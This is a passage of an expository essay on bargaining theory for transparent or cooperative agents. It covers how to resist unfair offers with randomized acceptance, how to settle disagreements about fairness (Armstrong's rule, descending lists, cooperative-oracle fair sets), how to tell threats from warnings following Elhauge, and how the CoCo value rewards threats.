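Many proposers can make a deal with someone else after a refusal. Yudkowsky's example of the buyer who can get his remaining paperclips next door shows why *d* has to include such alternatives. Suppose one responder refuses a proposer, who can then divide a similar 10 dollars with someone else who will accept an equal split. His disagreement payoff, *d*, is now 5 dollars. If the first responder still considers 5 dollars his fair share, *F* − *d* is zero and she can't safely accept any unfair offer.

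But his alternative may also change what counts as fair. If the first responder has no alternative of her own, the disagreement point is (5, 0), and the Nash bargaining solution gives him 7.50 dollars and her 2.50. By that standard, she can accept a demand for 9 dollars with a probability just under (7.5 − 5)/(9 − 5), or 62.5%. A better alternative for the proposer therefore makes refusal a weaker deterrent, but it may also make his demand less unfair.

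### When the proposer can try again

The same difficulty arises when the proposer can return to the same responder with a better offer. Suppose he demands 9 dollars, she accepts half the time, and after a refusal he offers an equal split, which she always accepts. He gets 9 dollars half the time and 5 the other half, so he averages 7 and she averages 3. Her refusal no longer deters him, because he loses only the chance of getting more than his fair share.

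He can do better still by lowering his demand a dollar each time she refuses. If he starts at 9 dollars and stops at 5, and she applies the formula to each offer as if it were the only one, he averages about 8.33 dollars.

She wrongly enters a disagreement payoff of zero, although a refusal leads to another offer. If a fair deal will follow any refusal, *d* is 5, and under the formula she should reject the demand for 9 outright. One participant in an online discussion suggested that she refuse to consider further unfair offers after the first refusal. This stops him from climbing slowly but still leaves him with an average of 7.

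One remedy is to make the random refusal final. If the proposer makes an offer before he knows her rule, she rejects it and explains that she will answer the next one with a single random draw, after which there will be no more offers. Alternatively, she can reject his early offers and make counteroffers that favor her until he stops improving his terms, then apply the rule to his last offer. This leaves more room for haggling, but she has to recognize which offer is really his last.

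She could also sometimes accept a fair offer made after she refuses an unfair one. If she accepted a demand for 9 dollars half the time, she could accept a later equal split just under one time in five, since at exactly one in five the demander would expect 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 5 dollars. But she would then turn down most of these later fair offers, and some of them may be honest.

A proposer may have good reasons to make a new offer after a refusal. He may try his best alternative and find that it is worse than he thought, or either side may learn something new about the value of the goods. Both lose a deal they now want if refusals are final, but letting new information reopen the talks gives a proposer a reason to claim that he has some. Readable code helps because the responder can check whether the proposer's program improves its offer after every refusal or only when certain facts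 change. She still has to rule out that he controls those facts, or that he withheld them at first to make an unfair offer.

### When demands are hard to see

A responder who reads a proposer's code may learn what the proposer intends to offer but not what the offer is worth. For example, a buyer can read the price in a contract but may have to guess at the quality of the goods. Wrong guesses about an offer's worth weaken the rule.

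Suppose the proposer can offer only 5 or 4 dollars, and the responder mistakes one for the other a fifth of the time. She always accepts what looks like 5, and accepts what looks like 4 with 81.7% probability, as a slope of 0.1 requires. A fair offer now earns him 4.82 dollars on average, because she sometimes refuses it by mistake, while an unfair one earns him 5.12. For the fair offer to earn him more, she has to accept apparent offers of 4 less than 74% of the time. She then refuses about 5% of fair offers, even if every offer is fair.

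This responder can commit to her probabilities in advance. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2023) studies responders who can't, and who choose the better option after seeing a noisy signal of the demand. His examples include a regulator deciding whether to close a polluting factory and a state deciding how to react to construction on a disputed island. In his model, a claimant demands a share of a pie, possibly more than all of it. If the responder accepts, she gets whatever is left, possibly a negative amount. If she rejects, both get zero.

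There are always equilibria in which the claimant asks for too much and the responder rejects everything. In every other equilibrium, the claimant demands exactly the whole pie, and the responder sometimes refuses. If she always accepted, he would demand more than the whole pie, and she would do better to refuse. If she expected him to demand less than the whole pie, she would accept regardless of the signal, and he would again ask for more. She is indifferent only when he demands the whole pie, so only then is she willing to accept after low signals and refuse after high ones. She must refuse just often enough that raising his demand by 1% lowers his chance of success by about 1%.

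The chance of agreement falls as the noise grows. With normally distributed noise, Wolitzky's condition gives a 70% chance of agreement when the standard deviation is half the pie and 38% when it equals the whole pie. (He reports the 70% figure for a variance of 0.5, but his condition gives about 56% for that variance.) Letting the claimant describe his demand doesn't help, because every claimant would make whichever statement was most likely to win acceptance. Visible payments help if they can be large enough to offset anything the claimant might secretly take.

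In a repeated version of the game, the responder can get more than zero if the claimant also sees the signal. If the signal is informative enough and the players are patient, almost any division is possible. The responder rejects claims when the signal crosses a known threshold, and if she fails to reject one, the players may end up in permanent conflict. If only she sees the signal, the claimant can't tell whether she rejected every claim she should have. Wolitzky shows that he then demands everything whenever she might accept, at least in equilibria where the players' strategies depend only on past events both sides saw. A responder who wants to deter unfair claims therefore benefits from publishing what she observes.

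Wolitzky's results also show that if a single refusal ends all dealings for good, the probability that the two sides are in permanent conflict approaches 1 over time in every equilibrium, because some signal will eventually lead the responder to refuse.

Allowing counteroffers doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the two sides take turns making demands, with noise as large as the pie and payoffs that shrink by 10% each round. Each demand has less than a 10% chance of acceptance, compared with 38% when there is only one demand. Each side benefits from making demands the other can see clearly and from seeing the other's demands poorly. Wolitzky suggests that a firm with skilled lawyers and a busy chief executive may therefore have an advantage, because it can offer clear contracts and credibly give counteroffers little attention.

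## When both sides resist: the cost of honest disagreement

So far, the responder has judged the proposer's demand by her own standard of fairness, which nobody has questioned. When two bargainers honestly disagree about what is fair, both have a reason to resist. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* calls for agents that can resist exploitation in this situation without cooperation breaking down entirely. How much the bargainers still cooperate depends on how they resist.

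Suppose A and B can divide a pie of size 1, and both get nothing without a deal. A thinks A deserves 0.6, while B thinks each of them deserves 0.5. Their claims add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 more than there is to divide. If each rejects every deal that falls short of its claim, they lose the whole pie because of a disagreement about a tenth of it.

Learning agents can make a similar mistake. Stastny and colleagues trained agents on a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. Some coins could only be collected together, and always cooperating on these gave the largest total but favored one player. An agent that aimed to limit inequality would let the disadvantaged player sometimes take a coin for itself. Some agents punished their partner's moves as defection, even though the moves served an impartial principle. Pairs that followed different principles did much worse than pairs that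 shared one. The researchers' more flexible agents check whether their partner is following a different principle before they punish. The rules below don't need this check, because they treat honest and dishonest claims alike.

### One side proposes and the other gambles

If A proposes its 0.6–0.4 split, B can use the reduced-probability rule and accept just under five sixths of the time. If we ignore the small margin, A expects 0.5 and B expects 0.333, for a total of 0.833. If B proposes an equal split instead, A accepts with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80%, and each expects 0.4, for a total of 0.8.

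Each side does better when it makes the proposal. A gets 0.5 instead of 0.4, and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.333. Two agents that read each other's code may have no obvious proposer, so they could also disagree about who proposes.

### Giving each side what the other thinks is fair

In the discussion of *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Stuart Armstrong suggested a rule that treats both sides alike. Each side names the division it considers fair, and each then gets the amount the other named for it. B named 0.5 for A, and A named 0.4 for B, so A's expected payoff is 0.5 and B's is 0.4. They can achieve this by splitting the pie 5:4 with probability 0.9 and otherwise making no deal, which gives A an expected 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

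The total is 0.9. A gets 0.5, the same as when it proposes 0.6 and B gambles, but B gets 0.4 instead of 0.333. The improvement comes from gambling on a more moderate deal. B can allow a 5:4 split nine times in ten, but a 6:4 split only five times in six because it gives A more.

In general, let *a* be A's claim and *b* be B's claim, and suppose they add up to more than 1. A gets 1 − *b* and B gets 1 − *a*, so the part of the pie they lose is

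*a* + *b* − 1

Under Armstrong's rule, the bargainers lose exactly the overlap between their claims, *a* + *b* − 1. If A proposes and B gambles, they lose (*a* + *b* − 1)/*a*, which is more unless A claims the whole pie. Armstrong's rule therefore loses little when the disagreement is small, but two bargainers who each claim everything still get nothing.

Armstrong argued that if neither bargainer may get more than the other considers fair, the best they can do is for each to get exactly that amount. In Yudkowsky's four-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where one agent considers (12, 12) fair and the other considers (11, 13) fair, this rule gives (11, 12). Both agents prefer that to (10, 11), the compromise in Yudkowsky's post.

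The agents can't share the missing 0.1 of the pie, because whoever received any of it would get more than the other considers fair. One commenter suggested giving it to a third agent, but noted that the agents might then bribe each other, and that the idea fails if everyone has to be a party to the deal. Other proposals, such as the renegotiating programs of DiGiovanni and colleagues, are meant to recover lost value for the bargainers.

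Armstrong pointed out that the two sides could also negotiate over their claims. If each lowers its claim by 0.05, the claims become compatible and the payoffs rise from (0.5, 0.4) to (0.55, 0.45). But an agent that expects to meet halfway has a reason to start with a higher claim. If A claims 0.8, the overlap is 0.3, each side gives up 0.15, and A gets 0.65. Armstrong acknowledged that such negotiations also leave room for blackmail.

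### Descending lists

Yudkowsky replied that he had in mind a different method, in which each agent writes a descending list of deals like his (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), starting with the one it considers fair. The agents then look for a deal that both lists allow. Yudkowsky suggests ending the list well above the Nash equilibrium if the deals become too lopsided, and falling back on that equilibrium as a last resort.

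Lists with the same steps explain the compromise in the four-round game. One agent's list starts with (12, 12) and (10, 11), the other's starts with (11, 13) and (10, 11), and they meet at (10, 11). With steps of this kind in the pie example, the lists are:

- A's list: (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.35), (0.4, 0.3)
- B's list: (0.5, 0.5), (0.45, 0.4), (0.4, 0.3)

They meet at (0.4, 0.3), which wastes 30% of the pie, three times as much as Armstrong's rule.

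Two lists with gaps between their entries may have no deal in common. A commenter therefore replaced the list with a function. For each payoff the agent might get, the function sets the highest expected payoff the agent will let the other side reach. This cap must rise with the agent's own payoff, so that the other side gets less when the agent gets less. The two agents then choose the best point that both caps allow.

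The penalty slope is now the amount by which an agent lowers this cap for each unit by which its own expected payoff falls short of its claim. If A gets *x*, B gets *y* and both use a slope of 0.1, the caps are

*y* ≤ 0.4 − 0.1(0.6 − *x*)

*x* ≤ 0.5 − 0.1(0.5 − *y*)

Both caps bind when A gets about 0.489 and B gets about 0.389. Each side's shortfall lowers the other's cap, so the penalties reinforce each other slightly. If both sides use a slope of *k*, each falls short of its claim by the overlap divided by 1 − *k*, and together they lose

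(*a* + *b* − 1) × (1 + *k*) / (1 − *k*)

A slope of zero gives Armstrong's result. A slope of 0.1 raises the loss by 22%, and a slope of 0.5, as in Yudkowsky's list, triples it.

| How A and B handle the disagreement | A expects | B expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reject every unfair deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both use caps with a slope of 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| B demands 0.5, A gambles | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
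| A demands 0.6, B gambles | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| Both use caps with a slope of 0.1 | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.878 |
| Each gets what the other thinks is fair | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.900 |

### Should a larger claim cost the claimant anything?

The commenter who introduced the function noticed that an agent's penalty also hurts the agent itself. When A cuts B's payoff, B lowers its cap on A. For fixed claims, each agent therefore does best with the smallest possible slope, and as the slopes shrink, the outcome approaches Armstrong's. But A gains little by lowering its slope. If B keeps a slope of 0.1, A's payoff rises only from 0.489 to 0.490 when A lowers its slope from 0.1 to zero, while B's rises from 0.389 to 0.4.

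However, claims may change. Suppose A raises its claim from 0.6 to 0.7. Under Armstrong's rule, A still gets 0.5 while B's payoff drops from 0.4 to 0.3, so A harms B without losing anything itself. If both use a slope of 0.1, A's own payoff falls from 0.489 to about 0.478, which gives A a reason not to raise its claim. B's payoff falls from 0.389 to about 0.278.

Another commenter considered this decisive against a slope of zero, because some agents, which the commenter called "pirates", break ties in whatever way is worst for the other side. Any positive slope restrains them. A small penalty also helps if agents make small errors, since even the slightest noise can tip an otherwise indifferent agent.

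B may need a steeper slope to deter a spiteful A, meaning one that values B's losses. The slope determines how much A loses for each unit of loss it causes B. When A raised its claim to 0.7, it lost 0.011 and B lost 0.111, a ratio of about one to ten. A slope of 0.1 therefore deters A only if A values B's loss at less than a tenth of an equal gain for itself.

With a slope of zero, A can also threaten B at no loss to itself. A can claim the whole pie, which leaves B with nothing and A with 0.5, and offer to return to claiming 0.6 if B lowers its claim to 0.4. When a commenter raised this problem, Armstrong agreed but replied that every system has it. He gave the example of choosing a dictator at random to decide the whole outcome, where each side can still promise to be a better dictator if the other promises the same. His reply shows that penalties can't rule out threats, but they can still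 make the threatener lose more by carrying them out.

The argument for a zero slope is that penalties waste value when both sides are sincere. One commenter thought zero was optimal for an agent that has reliably committed to ignoring blackmail, if the other side can read that commitment in its code. The commenter who worried about pirates called the penalty a kind of blackmail, but considered it acceptable because complying requires no sacrifice. That commenter also compared penalties to training wheels, and expected them to shrink toward zero among sufficiently intelligent agents that can read each other's decision procedures perfectly.

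This expectation seems too optimistic if some opponents give in. Suppose most of A's opponents claim 0.5 and hold firm, but a few will accept 0.4. If A claims 0.6 instead of 0.5, it gains 0.1 from each opponent who gives in. With a slope of 0.1 on both sides, it loses only about 0.011 against each one who holds firm. Overclaiming therefore benefits A on average if more than a tenth of its opponents give in. More generally, the share who give in must be greater than the slope, so at a slope of zero, a single such opponent is enough.

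Yudkowsky argued, without giving numbers, that if one exploitable agent tempts everyone else to claim more, the overclaimers will eventually meet each other and destroy a lot of value. With a slope of 0.1, two agents that each claim 0.6 get about 0.378 apiece, and two that each claim 0.9 get about 0.011 apiece.

The right slope therefore depends on the mix of opponents. In the example with claims of 0.6 and 0.5, a slope of 0.1 wastes an extra 2.2% of the pie compared with Armstrong's rule and deters overclaiming as long as fewer than a tenth of opponents give in. A slope of 0.5 deters overclaiming as long as fewer than half give in, but wastes an extra 20%. A small slope seems worth the small loss unless an agent is confident that nobody gives in and nobody is a pirate.

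A small slope doesn't prevent very lopsided outcomes. If B claims 0.9 and both sides use a slope of 0.1, B gets about 0.344 and A gets only 0.044. B would have done better by claiming 0.4, so the deal doesn't reward overclaiming. An agent that follows Yudkowsky's advice to end its list early would still reject it, because A loses little by refusing and B then loses much more by overclaiming.

### Fair sets

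Someone in the same discussion asked how the idea would work with more than two players. In 2017, Scott Garrabrant presented a version for any finite number of players, developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. It was part of a project on programs that consult a reflective oracle, a device that answers questions about programs, including those that consult the same oracle. More than one oracle can be consistent. For example, if two programs each cooperate with the same probability as the other, they might both always cooperate, both always defect, or both cooperate with any shared probability in between. *Cooperative Oracles Introduction* explains that the project looks for something like a Pareto optimum among these possibilities.

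The project's bargaining procedure considers only the outcomes in every player's fair set, where no player feels exploited, and picks one that is Pareto-optimal among them. This works only if the fair sets overlap. In experiments by Stastny and colleagues, agents that each accepted a set of fairness principles failed to coordinate only when the two sets shared no principles. *Cooperative Oracles* guarantees an overlap by restricting what counts as a fair set.

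A player must be able to express its standard of fairness as a response rule. Given everyone's strategies, the rule returns the strategies that the player would find acceptable for itself. The fair set is the set of outcomes in which the player is using one of the strategies its rule returns.

The rule must always return at least one strategy. If it returns two strategies, it must also return every random mixture of them. It must also have no sudden jumps, meaning that if a sequence of outcomes approaches a limit and the strategies returned for them approach a limit too, the rule returns the limiting strategy at the limiting outcome.

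These conditions guarantee an outcome that everyone finds acceptable. Applying every player's rule to an outcome gives strategies that combine into a set of new outcomes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, implies that at least one outcome belongs to the set it produces. In that outcome, each player uses a strategy that its own rule returns, so the outcome is in every fair set.

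The overlap also contains a best outcome in the sense the procedure needs, meaning that no other outcome in the overlap is better for one player without being worse for another. The overlap includes its own boundary and the players' utilities vary continuously, so each utility reaches a maximum there. To find a best outcome, we can take the outcomes in the overlap that are best for the first player, then choose those among them that are best for the second, and so on. This proves that a best outcome exists, but the procedure does not require the players to choose it this way.

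### Three Prisoner's Dilemmas

The post illustrates the procedure with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 unit and the other player gains 2. If the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*, their payoffs are 2*q* − *p* and 2*p* − *q*. Both get 1 if they always cooperate and 0 if they always defect.

**Equal payoffs.** In the first example, each player feels exploited if the other gets more. Player 1's fair set contains the outcomes with *p* ≤ *q*, because the player who cooperates more gets less. One suitable response rule for player 1 is to keep *p* if *p* ≤ *q* and otherwise lower it to *q*. Player 2's standard is the reverse, so only outcomes with *p* = *q* are fair to both players, and the procedure picks full cooperation from among them.

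**Two self-serving standards.** In the second example, each player thinks that it should cooperate 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. This would give it 1.1 and the other player 0.8. For every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1, it requires the other's payoff to be 0.1 lower than 0.8. These are caps with a penalty slope of 0.1. By symmetry, both players get the same payoff, *u*, at the best point in the overlap, so

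*u* = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − *u*)

This gives 0.9*u* = 0.69, so *u* is about 0.767. Both players cooperate about 77% of the time and lose 23% of what full cooperation would give them. Without the penalties, each would get 0.8, so most of the loss comes from the disagreement itself.

According to the post, other numbers might not give valid fair sets. With a slope of 1, for instance, player 1 would insist on getting at least 0.3 more than player 2. If player 2 always defects, no strategy achieves this, so player 1's response rule would return nothing. The steepest slope that works for these claims is 8/11, or about 0.73. But if both players use that slope, the only outcome in the overlap is mutual defection. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the players have a mutually acceptable outcome, but not that it is any better than having no deal.

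A slope of 0.1 creates the opposite problem. By its own standard, player 1 doesn't feel exploited even if it cooperates 33% of the time with someone who always defects. Player 1 then gets −0.33 and player 2 gets 0.66. Player 1 does worse than under mutual defection and player 2 does better, which Yudkowsky's condition for failed bargaining forbids. If player 2's fair set contains only outcomes in which it defects, the procedure might select this one. Player 1 would have to shrink its fair set to prevent this.

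In the third example, player 1 keeps its standard from the first, while player 2 accepts any outcome in which player 2 always cooperates. The procedure then allows payoffs from (2, −1), if player 1 always defects, to (1, 1), if player 1 always cooperates, because within this range one player can gain only if the other loses.

### Ties, degrees of fairness and the choice of standard

When the overlap contains several Pareto-optimal outcomes, the procedure picks one arbitrarily, and that choice determines whether the player who always cooperates gets 1 or −1.

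Even a bystander can create such ties. *Cooperative Oracles Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, a sequel, takes the example in which both players want equal payoffs and adds a third player who can't act and whose utility is the negative of the other two players' combined utility. Any change that helps both of them hurts the third player, so every outcome with *p* = *q* is Pareto-optimal, including mutual defection.

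The sequel solves this by first choosing an outcome for the players whose utilities and standards don't depend on the bystander's actions. Those two players then cooperate fully, whatever the bystander prefers. But a commenter pointed out that the solution fails if the bystander must give one of the two players an extra ten-billionth of a unit and chooses which. Both players' utilities then depend on the bystander, so the ties return. The reply accepted this objection and said the researchers had not yet found a good way to handle degrees of dependence.

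The procedure also doesn't handle degrees of fairness, since an outcome is either in a player's fair set or outside it. A cap lets a player demand more compensation as its own payoff falls, but a deal just inside the cap is fully acceptable and one just outside it is unacceptable. In the discussion of *Cooperative Oracles*, someone asked whether the method could use gradations instead. The closest suggestion in reply was to let players choose randomly between fair sets, which did not seem to bring any benefit.

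Another suggestion was to treat the Pareto-optimal outcomes as a new set of options and repeat the procedure until the set stopped changing. But the proof relies on each player being able to rule out outcomes through its own actions, and players may lose that ability once the procedure restricts the options to certain combinations of actions. Garrabrant later wrote that he did not intend to return to the subject.

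The procedure also takes the fair sets as given, although players might choose them strategically. In the example with two self-serving standards, if player 1 adopts player 2's standard, player 1 gets 0.8 instead of 0.767, and player 2 gets 1.1. A player therefore does slightly better by giving in to an opponent who won't change. So unless something pushes the players toward a shared standard, they face the original choice between yielding and refusing again when they choose their fair sets.

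## What counts as a threat, and why standard solutions reward it

Most of the bargainers so far could only withhold a deal, but some can also harm a person who turns one down. "No deal" may then mean that the two sides part ways, or that one harms the other first. A rule that measures gains from the disagreement point gives different results in the two cases.

### Offers, threats, warnings and promises

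Suppose Ben can build a wall on his own land that would block Ann's view, which is worth 30 dollars to her. He asks her for 8 dollars and says he will build the wall if she refuses.

If the wall is useless to Ben and costs him 2 dollars to build, his statement is a threat. A threat is a commitment to harm the other side, at no gain to oneself, in order to win a concession. If he wants the wall for shelter and would gain a net 5 dollars by building it, the same statement is a warning. He would have built it anyway, and Ann can now pay him an amount that leaves them both better off than if he built it.

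Now suppose the wall already stands, and Ben would have to spend 2 dollars to take it down. If he asks for 16 dollars, each of them gains 14. If he asks for 28, the offer is unfair, but Ann loses nothing by refusing because the wall just stays where it is. When Ben commits to removing the wall once she pays, he makes a promise, which differs from a threat in that its maker bears the expense when it works rather than when it fails.

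A warning can also come with an unfair price. If Ben wants the wall for shelter, he and Ann together gain 25 dollars if he doesn't build it, and they split that gain equally if Ann pays him 17.50. If he demands 28, Ann can follow the reduced-probability rule by accepting with a probability just under (17.5 − 5)/(28 − 5), or 54%.

### What would have happened otherwise?

The threat differs from the warning in what Ben would have done if he could not have gotten anything out of Ann. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, bases a legal test on this difference. He calls a threat contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had nobody been able to make the threat. He argues that courts should not enforce changes to a contract that one side won by making a contrived threat.

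He reasons that if the law prevents a warning, the act goes ahead and both sides lose an agreement they would have preferred. If the law deters a contrived threat, the act doesn't happen and the victim keeps the original contract. The threatener loses a concession, but could have bought it with a bonus if the change would have made the two sides better off in total. Agreements that follow a warning can still hurt outsiders. For example, a reporter who would have published a story anyway may sell her silence to the person it concerns. Both of them gain, but the public loses the story.

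A contrived threat can be credible. A supplier who would lose money by breaking a contract can still credibly threaten to withhold deliveries one day at a time, because each day's delay hurts the customer immediately, while the supplier pays only later, if the customer sues. Two other legal scholars, Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar, would enforce agreements won by credible threats. Elhauge objects that this reasoning can be circular. A threatener who follows through only to build a reputation does so to profit from future threats, which will be profitable only if courts enforce the resulting agreements.

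Elhauge also compares his baseline with two older ones. The economist Thomas Schelling asked whether the speaker would have found the act worthwhile immediately before making the threat. A speaker can get around this by preparing first, for example by taking on debts that reduce what she would pay in damages. Her threat is still contrived under Elhauge's test, because she would not have taken on the debts if she could not have made the threat. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the expected course of events, where "expected" covers both what is likely and what is morally required. Elhauge thinks the moral part backfires, because if someone is going to do wrong anyway, a ban on warning the victim only ensures that the wrong happens.

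Game theorists have proposed other baselines. Yudkowsky's condition for failed bargaining uses the Nash equilibrium. In an online discussion of blackmail, one participant suggested asking what the other agent would do if it did not think you could respond to incentives, which is close to Elhauge's test. Another participant objected that an agent that can't respond to incentives is not well defined, since it must respond to something.

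### Four hard cases

A bank that says it will repossess a house is usually giving a warning, because it would rather have the house than an unpaid loan. But if repossession costs more than the house is worth, and the bank does it only to keep other borrowers paying, then the bank looks like a threatener at the moment of default.

Elhauge's analysis of a dispute over Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, suggests an answer. In 2012, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could withhold new Medicaid money from states that refused to expand the program, but not take away the money they already received. Elhauge explains the difference by arguing that if Congress could not have attached the condition, it would have continued the old funding but not provided the new money. Similarly, a bank that could not repossess houses would not have made the loan. The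 borrower accepted the loan and the risk of repossession together, and could have turned both down.

Strikers lose pay and usually want to keep their jobs, so most would not stop work if they could gain nothing by it. Elhauge designed his test for contract disputes, but if we apply it here, the strike is a threat. Yet workers whose contract has run out are also just declining to sell their labor at the price on offer. The employer is worse off than it was last month, but no worse off than if these workers had never worked there. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public, because they start from different baselines.

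Suppose a seller values a lamp at 6 dollars and walks away from an offer of 9. She would take the 9 dollars if she could not influence the price, so her refusal is also contrived. The same is true of any responder who turns down 4 dollars in the ultimatum game. If acting against one's own immediate interest were enough to make a threat, all resistance to unfair offers would count as a threat.

The seller differs from Ben with his useless wall because she leaves the buyer no worse off than if they had never met. A workable definition of a threat therefore needs two baselines. The act must bring the person who does it no gain compared with what they would otherwise have done, and it must leave the other side worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other.

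The second baseline doesn't always match people's intuitions. Someone who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond leaves the parents no worse off than if he had been somewhere else. Many people would still call this extortion, because he ought to save the child for free. Nozick's moral baseline fits that reaction better.

Suppose building the wall would leave Ben no better or worse off. We then can't predict what he would have done without the threat, because he has no reason to prefer either option. The definition used here still counts his demand as a threat, since he gains nothing from the wall. Elhauge suggests that such cases are rare. Even if publishing a secret takes a blackmailer almost no effort, he first has to collect and document it, and he wouldn't do that without the prospect of a payment.

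However, a tiny change in Ben's tastes would make his demand a warning instead of a threat. If annoying Ann were worth one cent more to him than the wall costs, he would build it anyway. Ben therefore has a reason to acquire a taste for harm, or to fake one, and Ann has to ask whether he did so to become a fixed threatener.

### How often to give in to a threat

Once Ann has recognized a threat, she can respond to it as she would to an unfair offer. Let *G* be what the concession is worth to the threatener, and *C* what it costs him to carry out the threat. If she concedes with probability *p*, he expects

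*pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*

He gets zero if he makes no threat, so she wants this to be negative, which means that

*p* < *C* / (*G* + *C*)

This is the formula for unfair offers, with the fair payoff set to 0, the demanded payoff to *G* and the disagreement payoff to −*C*. For Ben's useless wall, *G* is 8 and *C* is 2, so Ann can concede with a probability just below 0.2.

The table shows what happens if Ben makes the threat regardless of Ann's policy and always carries it out when she refuses. He demands 8 dollars, and the wall would cost her 30.

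| Cost of the wall to Ben | Ann concedes with probability just under | Ann's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never concedes | 30.00 |
| 2 | 20% | 25.60 |
| 8 | 50% | 19.00 |
| 24 | 75% | 13.50 |

Ann can give in more often when the threat is expensive for Ben, because a few refusals are then enough to deter him. She never gives in to a threat that costs him nothing. The formula does not include the harm to Ann, so she should not give in more often even if the wall would cost her 300 dollars. That makes the rule hard to follow when the harm is severe and the threatener does not respond to incentives.

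The formula changes if Ben may be bluffing. If he backs down half the time, a refusal costs him only 1 dollar on average, and Ann has to concede less than one time in nine to deter him. Money he spends before he hears her answer lets her concede more often and still deter him. Suppose a blackmailer spends 2 dollars on gathering a secret, can publish it for free and demands 8 dollars. He loses money on average if his target pays less than a quarter of the time, but her policy deters him only if he can read it before he starts gathering.

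Samin extended the reduced-probability rule to threats and illustrates it with Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. He assumes that the fair payoff is 2 each, which the drivers can reach by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and each driver gets −100 if they crash. Against someone who has committed to going straight, Samin's driver swerves 97% of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than the fair payoff.

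If an agent knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, Samin advises it not to give in. An agent with some information can concede with a probability low enough to be sure that the threatener doesn't gain on average from the threat. For example, if Ann knows only that *G* is at most 12 and *C* is at least 1, she can concede just under one time in 13.

This advice assumes that Ann already knows she is facing a threat. Readers of Samin's post pointed out that a driver should swerve to avoid a rolling boulder, and that ignoring a lender's "threat" of repossession would end badly. If Ann can't distinguish threats from warnings, she has to treat them alike. If she then concedes rarely enough to deter threats, she will often fail to buy off people who really want their walls.

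### From Nash's threats to the CoCo value

Ann's policy treats the threat as something to deter. The classical theory of bargaining treats it as a source of bargaining power. Nash's original solution took the disagreement point as given, but Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended it to situations in which threats can play a role. (An earlier version for the RAND Corporation, Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation.) Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call this kind of model "variable-threat" bargaining. It has three steps:

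1. Each player commits to a threat, which is the strategy that player will follow if they fail to agree.
2. The payoffs from playing the two threats against each other become the disagreement point.
3. The players get the deal that the Nash bargaining solution picks for that disagreement point.

Both players know the third step when they take the first, so they choose threats for their effect on the final deal. Neither expects to carry out a threat, but a threat works only if the player who made it would carry it out. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, consider enforcement a problem in Nash's one-shot setting but find it much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts. Transparent bargainers can commit to a threat by writing it into their programs.

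The model becomes simpler with transferable utility, where the players can pay each other in a currency that both value alike. Let *M* be the largest total they can produce together, and let the threats lead to payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂. The players produce *M* and split the surplus over the disagreement point equally, so player 1 gets

*d*₁ + (*M* − *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = *M*/2 + (*d*₁ − *d*₂)/2

The threats can't change *M*, so they matter only through the difference *d*₁ − *d*₂. Player 1 chooses a threat to make this difference as large as possible, and player 2 chooses one to make it as small as possible. This is a zero-sum game, since one player's gain is always the other's loss. Every such game with finitely many actions has a single value, which is the result when both play as well as they can. The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, gives player 1 half of *M* plus half the value of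 this game, and player 2 half of *M* minus the same amount. Kalai and Kalai show that several earlier solutions, including Nash's, match it when utility is transferable.

Their main example has two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport, with 40 customers, and a beach, with 100. The first earns 1 dollar per hot dog and the second earns 2. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Together they earn the most, 240 dollars, if the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. In the contest over relative payoffs, both go to the beach, where the first earns 50 dollars and the second earns 100. The CoCo value splits the 240 dollars equally, then shifts half of the second vendor's 50-dollar lead from the first to the second, which gives the first 95 dollars and the second 145. The first vendor goes to the airport, earns 40 dollars and receives 55 from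 the second.

This result looks reasonable, partly because neither vendor is threatening the other in the sense defined above. Each earns more at the beach than at the airport whatever the other does, so both would go to the beach if they failed to agree.

### The option Bob never uses

The CoCo value looks less reasonable when a player can do damage. Suppose Bob chooses among three actions and Alice has only one, so she can influence him only by paying him.

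| Bob's action | Alice gets | Bob gets | Total | Bob's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Second | 70 | 20 | 90 | −50 |
| Third | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |

The second action gives the largest total payoff, 90. Bob's best threat is the third action, which puts him 100 ahead of Alice. The CoCo value therefore gives Bob 45 + 50 = 95 and Alice 45 − 50 = −5. To reach these payoffs, Bob takes the second action and Alice pays him 75.

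Alice would have been better off if Bob had ignored her, because he would then have taken the first action and left her with 0. The third action is a threat, since it would leave Bob 41 worse off than his best alternative.

Without the third action, Bob's best threat is the first, which would put him 41 ahead of Alice. He then gets 45 + 20.5 = 65.5 and Alice gets 24.5. The third action therefore gains Bob 29.5, even though he never uses it. If it made Alice lose 200 instead of 100, Bob would get another 50.

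An agent that resists threats would not pay 75 every time. If Alice considers 65.5 fair for Bob, she can accept his demand for 95 with a probability just under 65.5/95, or about 69%, so that he expects slightly less than 65.5. But if he makes the threat anyway and carries it out when she refuses, she loses about 34.5 on average.

### Should more options ever hurt their owner?

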